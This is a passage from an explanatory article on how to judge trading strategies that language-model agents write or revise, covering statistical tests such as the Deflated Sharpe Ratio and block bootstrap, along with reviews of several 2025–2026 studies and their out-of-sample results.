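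Most of the models were collections of decision trees with 178 inputs. Such models can memorise far more than a short prompt can, so written policies may gain less from a random split. But the same danger exists whenever a revising model reads about one day's trade and a gate scores the revision on the next day's.

Even when data is divided by time, results from a single year can be misleading. Bencsik and colleagues also gave the agents a practice year between the training data and the four scored years. Market relationships that year ran contrary to the rest of the history, so 96% of the valid models scored below zero in it, while 98% scored above zero in all four later years.

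In a second set of experiments, agents staked virtual money on their models. Across 361 models, practice scores and later scores correlated at −0.62. Eight agents reversed their predictions to suit the practice year, and 24 of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions lost money, compared with 16 of the other 714 stakes. Five of the eight agents reversed their predictions even though their own holdout data had supported the original direction.

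A greedy gate on the practice year would have selected the reversed predictions. Running more agents would not have exposed the mistake, because they would all have been tested on the same year. In one experiment, the daily results of agents using the same language model had a correlation of 0.81, so eight agents provided about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

### Gaps and walk-forward tests

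*Purging* removes any earlier case whose outcome extends into the gate period. In the futures data, an outcome is final 21 trading days after the prediction, so purging would remove a prediction made ten days before the gate period. An *embargo* adds a gap after the gate period. This helps in cross-validation, where each part of the history serves as gate data in turn and the training data can include later days. Bencsik and colleagues left 41 trading days between the training data and the practice year, and 88 between the practice year and the first scored year. When their prompt required cross-validation with a gap, no agent's reported score was more than 0.049 above its later score.

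A gap only removes overlap of a known length. One input in the futures data describes the previous two years, so its values before and after a 41-day gap still share most of their history. A market regime can also last much longer than any practical gap.

*Walk-forward testing* repeats the chronological split. For example, the owner runs the revision loop on data from 2016 to 2019 and tests the result on 2020, then runs the loop on 2016 to 2020 and tests on 2021, and so on. Each test year comes after the data used to write and choose the policy, and the test years together make a longer record than a single split would.

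However, each test year scores a different policy, so the combined result measures how well the loop usually works, which may differ from how good the final policy is. It also reflects only the one order in which events happened. As with a final holdout, changing the loop after seeing the results turns the test years into gate data.

### Resampling blocks of days

The standard error formula can be too small when returns depend on earlier returns. A *block bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty without assuming that days are independent. It works as follows:

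1. Cut the returns into blocks of consecutive days, for example 20 days long.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original.
3. Calculate the Sharpe ratio of the new series.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the ratios as the confidence interval.

The owner compares a revision with the incumbent by drawing the same blocks for both. *What survives honest evaluation?* uses the stationary bootstrap, a version with random block lengths. *Hard to Fool* resamples whole calendar weeks 2,000 times and requires the lower bound on profit to be above zero.

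The blocks must be long enough to keep related days together, but the longer they are, the fewer there are to draw from. Six months of trading contains only about six separate 20-day blocks. The method also relies on the observed period being typical, so if the gate data contain no crash, the resampled histories won't either.

### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

None of these methods corrects for choosing the best of many versions. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio, developed by the finance researchers David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, compares the winner with what luck would produce in a search of the same size. It builds on the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio,

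$$PSR(SR^*)=\Phi\left(\frac{\widehat{SR}-SR^*}{SE}\right),\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac14(\gamma_4-1)\widehat{SR}^2-\gamma_3\widehat{SR}}{T-1}}$$

where $\widehat{SR}$ is the measured ratio per period, SR* is the ratio to beat, and γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. Skewness measures whether large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are. For normally distributed returns, this standard error is the same as Lo's, except that it has T − 1 in place of T.

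For the deflated version, SR* is the expected best score among N worthless trials, calculated as in the earlier section on selection but scaled by the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. For 100 trials, the approximation gives an expected maximum of 2.53 standard deviations. If the trials' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is

$$0.5\times2.53\approx1.27$$

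Suppose the best of these 100 versions has a ratio of 1.8 over five years. That is about four standard errors above zero, which would be very strong evidence for a single strategy chosen in advance. But it is only (1.8 − 1.27) × √5 ≈ 1.2 standard errors above the threshold of 1.27. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is therefore about 0.88, below the usual requirement of 0.95. To pass, the version would have to keep up the same ratio for about nine and a half years in total. The 0.88 means that a strategy whose true ratio was exactly 1.27 would score below 1.8 about 88% of the time, not that this version has an 88% chance of having skill.

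The Deflated Sharpe Ratio depends heavily on which trials the owner counts. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, a portfolio that bought and held an equal amount of every share had a ratio of 0.99 in a small experiment. When the same portfolio was one of 102 trials in a wide search, its ratio fell to 0.45, although its returns had not changed. The lower figure is too harsh, because nobody found this portfolio by searching. But an owner who leaves failed trials out of the log sets the threshold too low.

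The threshold also assumes that the trials are independent and have no real differences in quality. It can be too high when some strategies really are better, and too low when the revising model reads earlier scores. Leakage can produce a ratio high enough to clear any threshold.

Another limitation of the Deflated Sharpe Ratio is that it tests whether an agent as a whole has skill, while most gates are meant to check whether a revision improved the agent. The invented agent's four versions had similar scores, so the threshold is only about 0.19. The version with the Monday rule gets a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.82, which is weak evidence that the agent has skill but does not test whether the rule helped. The original version, before any search, already had a Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio of 0.76 against zero.

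### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another method checks whether winning on one part of the history predicts success on the rest. It requires the daily returns of every version tried, including those the loop rejected. *What survives honest evaluation?* uses this procedure, called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

1. Divide the history into 16 blocks.
2. Choose eight blocks and find the version with the best Sharpe ratio on them.
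3. Rank that version against all the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner does no better than the median version on the other half. If the versions are worthless and independent, it should be around 0.5. A much lower value suggests that the best versions stay ahead of the others.

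The thousands of splits reuse the same few years, so they are not independent tests. Many of them also test a version on days before those used to choose it, and trades can cross the borders between blocks. The method also compares versions only by rank. In one search, the winner stayed ahead of versions that mostly lost money, so the probability of backtest overfitting was just 0.01, yet the winner did badly on later data.

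Revision loops add another problem because the revising model has often read results from the whole history before the procedure splits it. The Monday rule was based on four bad Mondays. If two fall in each half, the rule will look good on both halves, and this will count as a successful test on unseen data. The estimated probability of backtest overfitting can therefore be far too low when a loop uses the same data for feedback and selection.

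### What can a gate decide with a few months of data?

The next table shows how large an effect must be for a gate to detect it 80% of the time at the 5% level. The last column applies when the returns of the revision and the incumbent have a correlation of 0.95.

| Length of gate data | True Sharpe ratio needed | True gain over the incumbent needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 1.1 |
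| 1 year | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 0.35 |

Few revisions to an ordinary trading policy will raise its true Sharpe ratio by 1.6. With three months of data, greedy acceptance would keep a revision that adds 0.2 to the true ratio about 62% of the time and one that subtracts 0.2 about 38% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Even a very high score can be misleading after a search. One rule in *Hard to Fool* had a Sharpe ratio of 3.34 over six months of validation and 0.26 over the next six.

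A strategy that makes many independent bets each day can have a ratio high enough to distinguish its skill from luck within months. *What survives honest evaluation?* gives high-frequency trading as an example. An agent that trades shares in a few large companies once a week doesn't have this advantage.

A few months can still reveal faults that affect almost every trade, such as invalid orders or excessive costs. They can also show whether an agent follows a new rule. Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, and the agent's average share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points. The share was lower with the instruction in all six pairs of runs. A short gate can confirm such a change, but it would take years of returns to tell whether the rule makes more money for the same risk.

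## What happened when strategies found by language models met unseen data?

Most published tests of trading systems built on language models are too short to separate skill from luck. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, used language models to classify 91 papers on such systems, 75 of which included a trading test. The median test covered 12 months, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1. Of the tests, 51% deducted no trading costs, and only 9% corrected a result for the number of trials. Another 23 papers gave a trial count, but 13 of them counted repeated runs of one strategy with different random seeds, not the number of strategies tried. The 91 papers come from Zhang's own collection, so the shares may differ in the wider literature.

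A few studies from 2026 describe their searches in enough detail to show how the winners did on later data and why.

### Searches on Bitcoin prices

Kvasiuk and colleagues report the largest gains, from their system MadEvolve. In their simulator, the strategy makes one decision a minute. It places a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell at a set price, and the order fills in full if the market price passes that level during the next minute. The starting strategy forecasts returns from three averages of recent returns, turns the forecast into a target position and places an order to move towards it.

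A pool of language models rewrote parts of this code. The program selected versions by their 2024 profit after fees and price impact, and tested the winners on data from 1 January to 10 October 2025.

| What the models could rewrite | Profit 2024 | Profit 2025 | Multiple of starting strategy's profit, 2024 / 2025 | Sharpe ratio, 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting strategy) | $83,000 | $47,000 | 1 / 1 | 4.81 / 3.82 |
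| Target position | $533,000 | $271,000 | 6.4 / 5.8 | 4.83 / 4.45 |
| Order placement | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 27.0 / 25.6 | 6.49 / 5.12 |
| Position and orders | $973,000 | $473,000 | 11.8 / 10.1 | 6.51 / 5.11 |
| Position, orders and forecast inputs | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 22.4 / 15.5 | 8.85 / 5.65 |

In the widest search, which also covered the forecast inputs, the winner's profit fell by 61% from 2024 to 2025, partly because the 2025 period was shorter. Its profit per day fell by about half, from $5,070 to $2,560. The starting strategy's daily profit also fell, by 27%, although no search had selected it, so 2025 was probably a harder year for this kind of trading. Comparing each winner with the starting strategy in the same year removes much of that shared change. On this measure, the winner of the order-placement search kept 95% of its 2024 advantage and the winner of the widest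 search kept 69%.

Kvasiuk and colleagues also calculated the profit that each successive leader on 2024 data in the widest search would have made in 2025. That profit rose more than tenfold over the whole search, but not steadily. The program leading after about 109 trials had an excellent backtest but lost money on 2025 data, and anyone who stopped the search before it was replaced at about trial 135 would have deployed it.

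The 2025 data may not have been completely unseen. In early pilot runs, the models wrote strategies with many adjustable constants, which fitted the validation period well but failed out of sample. Kvasiuk and colleagues then penalised programs with more than 15 to 20 constants. The penalty was sensible, but if the pilots used the same 2025 prices, those prices helped shape the final design.

### How much of the gain was position size?

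Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain the result of the widest search. They measure the winner's 2024 profit in standard deviations of the starting strategy's profit, about $17,200 each. As noted earlier, that standard deviation is too small for candidates that take bigger risks.

At the winner's trading volume, 14.6 times the original, the starting strategy would have earned about $545,000 in 2024, according to the paper's formula. That is 27 standard deviations above its actual profit, with no improvement to the trading rule. Because a strategy can pass this test just by trading at a larger scale, passing it is not good evidence against p-hacking. A better test would use the spread of profits among the candidates, or a measure that does not depend on position size.

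If the winning strategy were no better than the starting one, with a true Sharpe ratio of 4.81, its 2024 score of 8.85 would be about 4 standard errors too high. Kvasiuk and colleagues counted 335 trials, but the run scored 743 programs, so the expected gain from luck alone has a ceiling of 3.6 standard errors rather than 3.4. The 2024 score is therefore only slightly above the ceiling, which doesn't account for earlier scores guiding the search. The starting strategy's 4.81 is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 1.

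The held-out gain is more convincing. In 2025 the winning strategy earned 1.9 times what the starting strategy would have earned at the same volume, so the gain did not come only from larger positions. Its Sharpe ratio of 5.65 over nine months is about five standard errors above zero, so luck is unlikely to explain its simulated profit.

It is less certain that it beat the starting strategy after adjusting for risk. The lead of 1.83 is about 1.6 standard errors if the two strategies' daily profits have a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.5 if the correlation is 0.8. All four searches raised the 2025 Sharpe ratio, but their results are not independent because they share a starting point and the same nine months.

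Profit alone can be a misleading measure of how well a strategy transfers. In a separate search with Claude Code, the best strategy earned 7.1 times the starting strategy's profit in 2024 and 7.3 times in 2025. But it did so mainly by trading more, and its 2025 Sharpe ratio was 3.54, lower than the starting strategy's 3.82. When Kvasiuk and colleagues repeated the search with a slightly different prompt, profit rose by only 49% in 2024 and 44% in 2025, so one run is a poor guide to what such a search usually finds.

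### Better forecasts and worse trading

In another MadEvolve search, the models rewrote only the inputs to the forecast, and the program selected versions by forecasting accuracy instead of profit. The selected version used 77 inputs instead of 3. The average daily rank correlation between its forecasts and later returns was 0.110 in 2024 and 0.099 in 2025, compared with 0.074 and 0.059 for the original. The improvement in forecasting carried over almost completely to 2025, but the trading profit did not.

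| Forecast | Execution settings | Profit 2024 | Profit 2025 | Sharpe ratio 2025 | Largest fall from a peak, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Default | $82,600 | $46,800 | 3.82 | $8,200 |
| Evolved | Default | $206,900 | $27,800 | 2.47 | $49,100 |
| Original | Re-tuned | $225,200 | $103,100 | 4.15 | $16,800 |
| Evolved | Re-tuned | $730,800 | $160,000 | 4.15 | $87,900 |

With the default settings, the evolved forecast earned 2.5 times as much as the original in 2024 but 41% less in 2025. Kvasiuk and colleagues blame the settings, which suited the original forecast. The evolved forecast varies about five times as much, so the same settings turn it into quite different trades. After the researchers used an optimiser to re-tune eight settings for each forecast on 2024 data, with 120 trials each, the evolved forecast earned the most in 2025.

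The mismatch was just as large in 2024, when the default settings produced excellent results, so it alone cannot explain why the evolved forecast fell behind a year later. After both were re-tuned, the evolved forecast still had no better Sharpe ratio than the original. It earned 55% more, but its largest loss was five times as big. It kept only 28% of its daily profit from 2024, while the original kept 59%.

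Claude Code's forecast had more encouraging results. With default settings it lost $27,200 in 2025, but after re-tuning it earned $235,400 with a Sharpe ratio of 5.27. Kvasiuk and colleagues suggest that limiting the inputs may have helped, since the search allowed at most ten and rejected any that closely duplicated another. They also suspect that combining prices from several exchanges created artificial patterns, which would make returns look more predictable than they are on any real exchange.

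Several things could make improvements in execution transfer better than improvements in forecasting. A new rule for placing orders changes many trades at once, and the backtest measures its effect on profit directly. Claude Code's best strategy made about 306,000 trades in 2024, enough that a backtest can measure even a small average saving per trade quite precisely. The signal in a forecast is much weaker. Even the evolved forecast explained only 0.4% of the variation in ten-minute returns, and a new input often repeats what the others already capture.

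Execution also depends on how orders get filled, which is more stable than the direction of prices. This simulator fills orders by the same rule in both years, so some of the advantage is guaranteed to carry over. The order-placement strategy could therefore keep nearly all of its advantage in 2025 and still perform worse on a real exchange, where other traders may get their orders filled first.

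### A prompt tuned to predict share returns

In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) applied the same idea to a written prompt. A Qwen model with fixed weights read each day's news and company filings for 38 American shares and funds, and scored features such as sentiment, importance and how much the reports contradicted one another. Claude revised Qwen's prompt. The main measure of each revision was the mean daily rank correlation between Qwen's output and returns over the next five days, divided by the standard deviation of that daily correlation.

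The original prompt scored −0.024 on data from January 2025. Five revisions scored between −0.175 and +0.104, and the best one added worked examples of how to rate a news story. But January 2025 had only 20 trading days, so the score of a prompt with no predictive power would have a standard error of about 0.22. The best of six such prompts would score about 0.28 on average if their scores were independent, so luck could easily explain the best revision's +0.104.

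In February 2025, the only later month on which Yang scored the prompts, the winning prompt scored −0.044, compared with −0.212 for the original. This contradicts Yang's claim in the summary that the signal held on unseen data, with a correlation above 0.15. The figures above 0.15 match results from 2023 and 2024, which Yang used to train the trading agent. They are also ratios of the kind used to score the prompts, and the average correlations used to calculate them were only 0.03 to 0.04.

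Yang then gave the scores to a trading agent trained by trial and error on 2023 and 2024 data. The table shows average Sharpe ratios over five training runs. The economic data include interest rates and a measure of expected market volatility.

| Information given to the agent | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and news scores | −0.41 | 1.00 |
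| Prices and economic data | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| All three | −0.27 | 1.04 |

The first half of 2025 included a market shock caused by tariffs, and the second half was calmer. Yang concludes that news about individual companies is useful in calm markets but adds noise when a shock moves all shares together. This is plausible, but the experiment gives little support for it, because Yang found no significant improvement over prices alone in either half. The spread between training runs was often larger than the differences in the table, and even if every run had given the same result, a half-year Sharpe ratio would have a standard error of about 1.4. Because the scores had not predicted returns in February, the agent may have been trading on noise in both halves.

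The first half also includes January, the month Yang used to choose the prompt. The agent with news scores did badly even though its test period overlapped with its gate data.

### Small drops and missing failures

A search can also show little overfitting because it never fitted the past very well. *FactorBench* (2026) compared 4,914 candidate factors, which are formulas that rank shares by expected return, produced by nine automated methods in five markets. Factors from methods based on language models lost less of their correlation with returns between the training and test periods than factors from methods such as genetic programming. But their training correlations were lower, and their test results were not consistently better. Anyone choosing between search methods should therefore compare performance on unseen data as well as the size of the drop.

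Selective publication can hide the drop entirely. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a project that had released a catalogue of 1,837 formulas, none of which had reversed on later data. The project had left out every formula whose later result was zero or negative, which guaranteed this perfect record. The paper then tested a fuller set of 1,047 formulas on forty Chinese shares in 2024 and 2025. Of the 923 that produced a usable score, 73% had a positive relationship with later returns. However, simple untrained reference formulas also had positive scores, so the 73% does not show that the agent had found anything new.

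### A search with every trial on record

The independent researcher Eray Gençay built a system that makes such omissions difficult. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, a language model can only combine approved indicators and portfolio rules into a trading plan. It cannot write code or run its own backtests. The same program tests every valid plan, deducts trading costs, and adds the result to a permanent list of trials.

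Gençay ran searches on 2017 to 2021 data for 453 large American shares and kept 2022 to 2025 for the final test. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies. The best of these bet against recent price moves and took trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio during the search was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for an equal-weighted portfolio of all the shares. Across the 102 recorded trials, including the starting ones, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone was 1.21. The strategy beat that threshold, but not by enough to pass the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test. On the later data, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it earned 4.7% over four years while the equal-weighted portfolio earned 40.8%.

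A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more varied ideas and did worse. The Sharpe ratio of its best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33 on unseen data, and the strategy lost 29%. On a set of 39 funds that track shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, the Sharpe ratio of the best strategy found fell from 0.37 to −0.23, and the strategy lost 21% over nine years.

The winners of five shorter searches on the shares, with 18 trials each, did better. All five made money on the later data, with returns of 26% to 33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. But none passed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test, because each had scored lower during the search than the best of 18 worthless strategies would be expected to score. The five successes are also much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be, because all the winners used the same basic idea, three were nearly identical, and they traded over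 the same four years.

### Why failing certification does not prove a lack of skill

*What survives honest evaluation?* calls a strategy certified when the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio on later data excludes zero. But it judges the five repeated searches by the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which uses only data from the search, and all five fail. They would probably have failed the first test too. The standard error over four years is about 0.5, so even the best of them, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.70, has an interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.7.

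An S&P 500 index fund would fail for the same reason: four years are too few to certify a Sharpe ratio near 0.7. The fund's ratio over those years was 0.67, about the same as those of the five discovered strategies. It passed in the test on 39 funds, where its ratio was 0.85, but that test covered nine years.

A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 has only about a 22% chance of being certified after four years, compared with 2.5% for a strategy with no skill. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely should still put the chance of skill at 44% after the strategy fails. The failure is weak evidence against skill because most strategies with a true ratio of 0.6 would fail too.

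The same test can rule out larger claims, such as the ratio of 1.69 in the GPT-4.1 strategy's backtest. If that had been the true ratio, a result of 0.18 over four years would have been about three standard errors too low. Either the backtest was badly inflated or the market changed, though the strategy may still have a little skill.

### Putting the threshold inside the search

Researchers usually apply the Deflated Sharpe Ratio after a search has ended. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, made a similar threshold part of the gate. A new strategy replaces the incumbent only if it has the best score so far and beats the best score expected from luck. The program recalculates this threshold after every trial. When the search ends, it checks the winner again against the final threshold.

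Gençay ran 53 searches, most with a budget of 100 strategies. All 16 searches without the threshold reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it reported no discovery. The one strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The intervals for all the other strategies in the study also included zero.

The new gate clearly changed what the searches reported, but we cannot tell from the study how many good strategies it would reject. Any gate that rejects nearly everything will look accurate when there are few good strategies to find. The typical interval extended 0.9 in either direction, so moderate skill could have gone unnoticed, and Gençay did not test the gate on a planted strategy with known skill.

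A moving threshold also creates a new way to cheat, because testing many mediocre strategies could lower it and help the best one pass. The threshold is the standard deviation of the scores so far, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of trials. After 50 trials, adding one more strategy with an average score lowers the standard deviation by about 1% but raises the factor by only about 0.26%, so the threshold falls by about 0.7%.

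To measure this effect, Gençay replayed earlier searches with 30 mediocre near-copies added, and the threshold typically fell by 0.18. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation cut the fall to 0.05, and never letting the threshold go down prevented it. There is little evidence that the language models exploited the weakness themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not. Each figure comes from only three searches.

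Because so many trials were near-copies, about 100 trials contained only 6 to 8 independent series of returns by one measure. Gençay estimates that this makes a threshold set for 100 independent trials too strict by 0.19 to 0.36 in Sharpe ratio. Gençay still used the full count, because correcting for similarity inside the loop would further reward the search for producing copies.

The threshold can also save money by ending a search early. In three searches, the program stopped once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search. They also reported no discovery. None of them had a planted strategy to find, so nobody knows how often stopping this early would miss a real one.

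### One use of the final holdout

*Hard to Fool*, by the same Zhang who classified the 91 papers, describes a system that separates proposing from deciding more strictly. In its current version, a small language model fills in a form that specifies when to trade, under what price conditions and with which type of option contract. Fixed code does all the testing. The system freezes the data periods, costs, gates and number of trials before the first test. It rejects near-copies of earlier ideas and does not count them as trials.

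A strategy must first pass every gate on the discovery data. It has to make a minimum number of trades and be profitable after costs, even when those costs are raised. At most three strategies then move on to the validation data, where the system divides the 5% error rate among them. The system opens the final holdout only when a person instructs it to. It writes a permanent record before reading the data, so the holdout counts as used even if the program crashes.

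The clearest example is a rule that a language model proposed in its thirteenth run. The rule sold options on a Nasdaq-100 index fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. Each trade collected a fee at the start and lost money if the fund fell too far by the end of the day. The rule traded only when the fee was more than 10% of the maximum payout.

| Stage | Dates | Trades | Average profit, as a share of the maximum payout | Sharpe ratio |
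|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | January 2024 to August 2025 | 221 | 5.69% | 2.94 |
| Validation | August 2025 to February 2026 | 43 | 4.82% | 3.34 |
| Final holdout | February to August 2026 | 72 | 0.52% | 0.26 |

The rule passed every gate in the first two stages. On the final holdout, average profit per trade fell by about 90%, and the rule lost money in one half of the period. It still passed eight of the nine gates and would have made money even at double the costs, but Zhang rejected it because a strategy must pass all nine.

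The fall in the Sharpe ratio from 3.34 to 0.26 does not prove that the rule was worthless. A Sharpe ratio over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and probably more for a strategy with rare but large losses, so the fall is only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. But the high validation score came from just 43 trades, and a loop with greedy acceptance would have put the rule into use based on that score.

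Zhang's table of all the campaigns has 25 entries, some of which combine two related campaigns. Two entries produced a result that survived, one still needs data for its main test, and the other 22 ended without a result that met the required standard. In a search for overnight trades in S&P 500 options, none of a language model's 40 proposals passed the discovery stage. A rule based on price trends passed all nine discovery gates but then lost 0.22% per session in validation, and another options strategy failed at its final holdout.

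In one of the two surviving results, shares with a larger proportion of trading away from public exchanges tended to have lower returns over the next 1, 5 and 20 days. The relation was negative in every year from 2021 to 2026, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8. In the other result, the shares that fell most on days when the whole market crashed tended to recover afterwards. Zhang had registered the opposite hypothesis for that campaign, that large moves in individual shares would continue, so the recovery needs confirmation on new data more than a result predicted in advance would.

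Zhang presents both surviving results as research findings, not trading strategies. Only two of the table's 25 entries mention a language model, and neither is a surviving result. The campaigns are therefore better evidence of how strict the gates are than of how well language models find strategies.

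## What if the agent keeps revising itself while it trades?

Some agents revise their policy while they trade. For example, a language model reads the latest trades and profits at the end of each week and changes the instructions for the next week. A revision cannot fit next week's prices because they don't exist yet, so the agent's running record is out of sample, like the test years in walk-forward testing.

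But like those test years, it gives little evidence about any single version of the policy. If the policy changes every five trading days, each version has only five days of results, and a Sharpe ratio over five days has a standard error of about 7. Nobody can test a revision on next week's market before using it. Wang points out that each live trading day happens only once, so a model released next year can't be tested live on the days that today's leaderboards cover.

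Suppose the invented agent adds its Monday rule during live trading. The rule affects one day a week, so a month later there are four more Mondays to judge it by. The revising model was originally misled by a sample of the same size.

Revising after losses also makes useless revisions look good. An agent with no skill and a daily standard deviation of 0.9% loses an average of 1.6% in a losing week, and its return the following week averages zero. If a model rewrites the policy after every losing week, results will seem to improve by 1.6 points on average, whatever it writes.

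### Gates for a policy already in use

The simplest option is to have no gate and apply each revision immediately. A waiting period limits how often the policy can change and gives each version more days of evidence. *SHARP* (2026) uses a slower schedule, in which a set of trading rules evolves on four months of data, candidates must pass a one-month validation period, and the best version stays frozen for a two-month test. Validation results from a single month are still very noisy.

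An owner can also run the revision on a paper account, which trades pretend money at live prices, while the current version keeps trading real money. Both versions then face the same market. If their returns have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 1.1 after 20 days, compared with 3.5 for either ratio alone.

Even identical policies can earn different profits on such accounts. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents that traded cryptocurrencies, some with real money. Profits from exact copies of one prompt template differed by about $3,500. In another comparison, shifting the same agent's start time by 15 minutes changed a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. They recommend running identical copies first and treating any difference smaller than the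 gap between those copies as noise. They also treat the market day as the unit of evidence, because trades opened on the same day share the same price moves. Confidence intervals based on individual trades were about 2.5 times too narrow.

The owner of a paper account will probably check the results every day. Barton and colleagues kept recalculating one p-value, and it went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. The anytime-valid tests described earlier allow for such repeated checking.

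Replay is much faster. A program feeds recorded inputs to the old and new policies and compares their decisions. This can show whether a revision changes any decisions, but it cannot show that the change will make money. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to compare models and warn that the results don't show how profitable the models would be in live trading. If the revising model has already read about those days, scoring the replayed decisions by what happened next is another backtest on the feedback data.

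Finally, a person can approve each revision. They may know things the backtest leaves out, but they have no more evidence than the agent about whether a new rule will make money. Restoring the old text may also not be enough to undo a bad revision. One agent in the fleets ran 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that had been deleted, and it was still citing that text three weeks later.

### EvolveTrade: a new policy every five days

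Kim and colleagues' ungated system, EvolveTrade, rewrites its whole policy every five trading days. They simulated it over six separate months, with GPT-5-mini trading in the first three and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the last three.

The table gives annualised Sharpe ratios, and those for the agents are averages over three runs. The "strategy revised" agent rewrites its trading strategy but not its instructions for using tools.

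| Month | Fixed policy, no tools | Fixed policy, with tools | Strategy revised | EvolveTrade | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.55 | 2.87 | 3.86 | 5.12 | 4.21 |
| April 2025 | −1.66 | −1.54 | −3.09 | −2.53 | −0.44 |
| September 2025 | 5.88 | 6.45 | 7.76 | 8.43 | 8.35 |
| November 2025 | −1.89 | −1.99 | −1.04 | −1.03 | 0.16 |
| February 2026 | −2.04 | 2.70 | 3.92 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
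| April 2026 | 9.07 | 6.62 | 3.66 | 4.73 | 11.30 |

Among the language-model agents, EvolveTrade had the best ratio in three of the six months. A fixed policy did best in both Aprils, and the agent that revised only its strategy did best in February 2026. Buying and holding the 15 shares beat EvolveTrade in three of the six months.

Each month has about 20 trading days, so the standard error of one of these ratios is

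$$\sqrt{\frac{252}{20}}\approx 3.5$$

The three repeated runs show how much the results vary when the same agent trades the same days again, because the language model's answers differ. They do not measure the uncertainty from testing on a single month, since all three share that month's market luck. In January, EvolveTrade's ratio had a standard deviation of 0.51 across runs, so the average of three has a standard error of about 0.3 from this source. A hundred runs would reduce that to 0.05, but would leave the uncertainty of about 3.5 from having only one January.

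The fairest test of revision compares EvolveTrade with the fixed policy that has the same tools. EvolveTrade had the higher Sharpe ratio in four months and the lower in two. The difference averaged 0.39 in its favor, with a standard error of 0.67 based on the spread between months, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect or some harm. Kim and colleagues also tested revision without tools, which lowered the Sharpe ratio in five of the six months.

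One day accounts for much of the January result. On 24 January, EvolveTrade held 2.9% of its money in the chipmaker Nvidia, while the fixed policy held 10.7%. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on the next trading day, when EvolveTrade lost 0.03% and the fixed policy lost 1.11%. The gap that day was 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.80 for the whole month. The revised policy gave less weight to short-term gains and good news, which was a sensible reason to hold less of a volatile share, but the size of the benefit depended on that one fall.

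EvolveTrade held 27% cash in April 2025, compared with 17% for the better fixed policy, and 40% in April 2026, compared with 4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that it therefore missed gains in the 2025 recovery and the 2026 rise. In Wang's benchmark, exposure to the market and to broad investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, so a revision can look good or bad just because it changes how much cash the agent holds.

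The revisions could also be very specific. By 10 September 2025, after about a week of trading, one policy contained a formula that ranked shares by 0.5 × momentum score − 0.2 × volatility score − 0.8 × penalty for past falls. A week of returns is too little data to tell whether 0.8 is a better weight than 0.4. The formula may still be useful if the model drew it from general knowledge of investing.

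Kim and colleagues also varied the time between revisions. Over the three GPT-5-mini months, the average Sharpe ratio was 1.92 with daily revision, 3.25 with revision every three days, 3.67 with every five and 3.50 with every seven. The fixed policy with tools averaged 2.59, so daily revision did worse than no revision. Kim and colleagues suggest that daily revision overfits to recent results, which is plausible, but three months are too few to confirm it. The five-day setting also did best on the same months used in the main comparison.

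In a longer run of 50 trading days, EvolveTrade's ratio was 4.00, compared with 2.94 for the fixed policy. That run started in September 2025, so it overlaps one of the six months.

### ATLAS: when reflection makes trading worse

Papadakis, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, adapted OPRO, the early prompt optimiser, to an agent that trades one share. After every five trading days, a model reads the earlier prompts with their scores and writes a new one. The score depends on the return over those five days:

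$$s=50+250\times\text{return}$$

with limits at 0 and 100. The system accepts any new prompt that keeps the required template, whatever its predecessor scored.

Each prompt trades in a different week, so its score depends on both the quality of the prompt and the movement of the share price. With the same prompt, a fully invested agent scores 60 in a week when the share rises by 4% and 40 in a week when it falls by 4%. The original OPRO avoided this by scoring all its instructions on the same problems.

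Papadakis and colleagues compared these revisions with a fixed prompt and with weekly *reflection*, in which a model writes feedback on recent trades for the agent to interpret. They used seven models and three shares over the same two months of 2025. Eli Lilly represented a volatile, falling market, Exxon Mobil a flat one and Nvidia a rising one.

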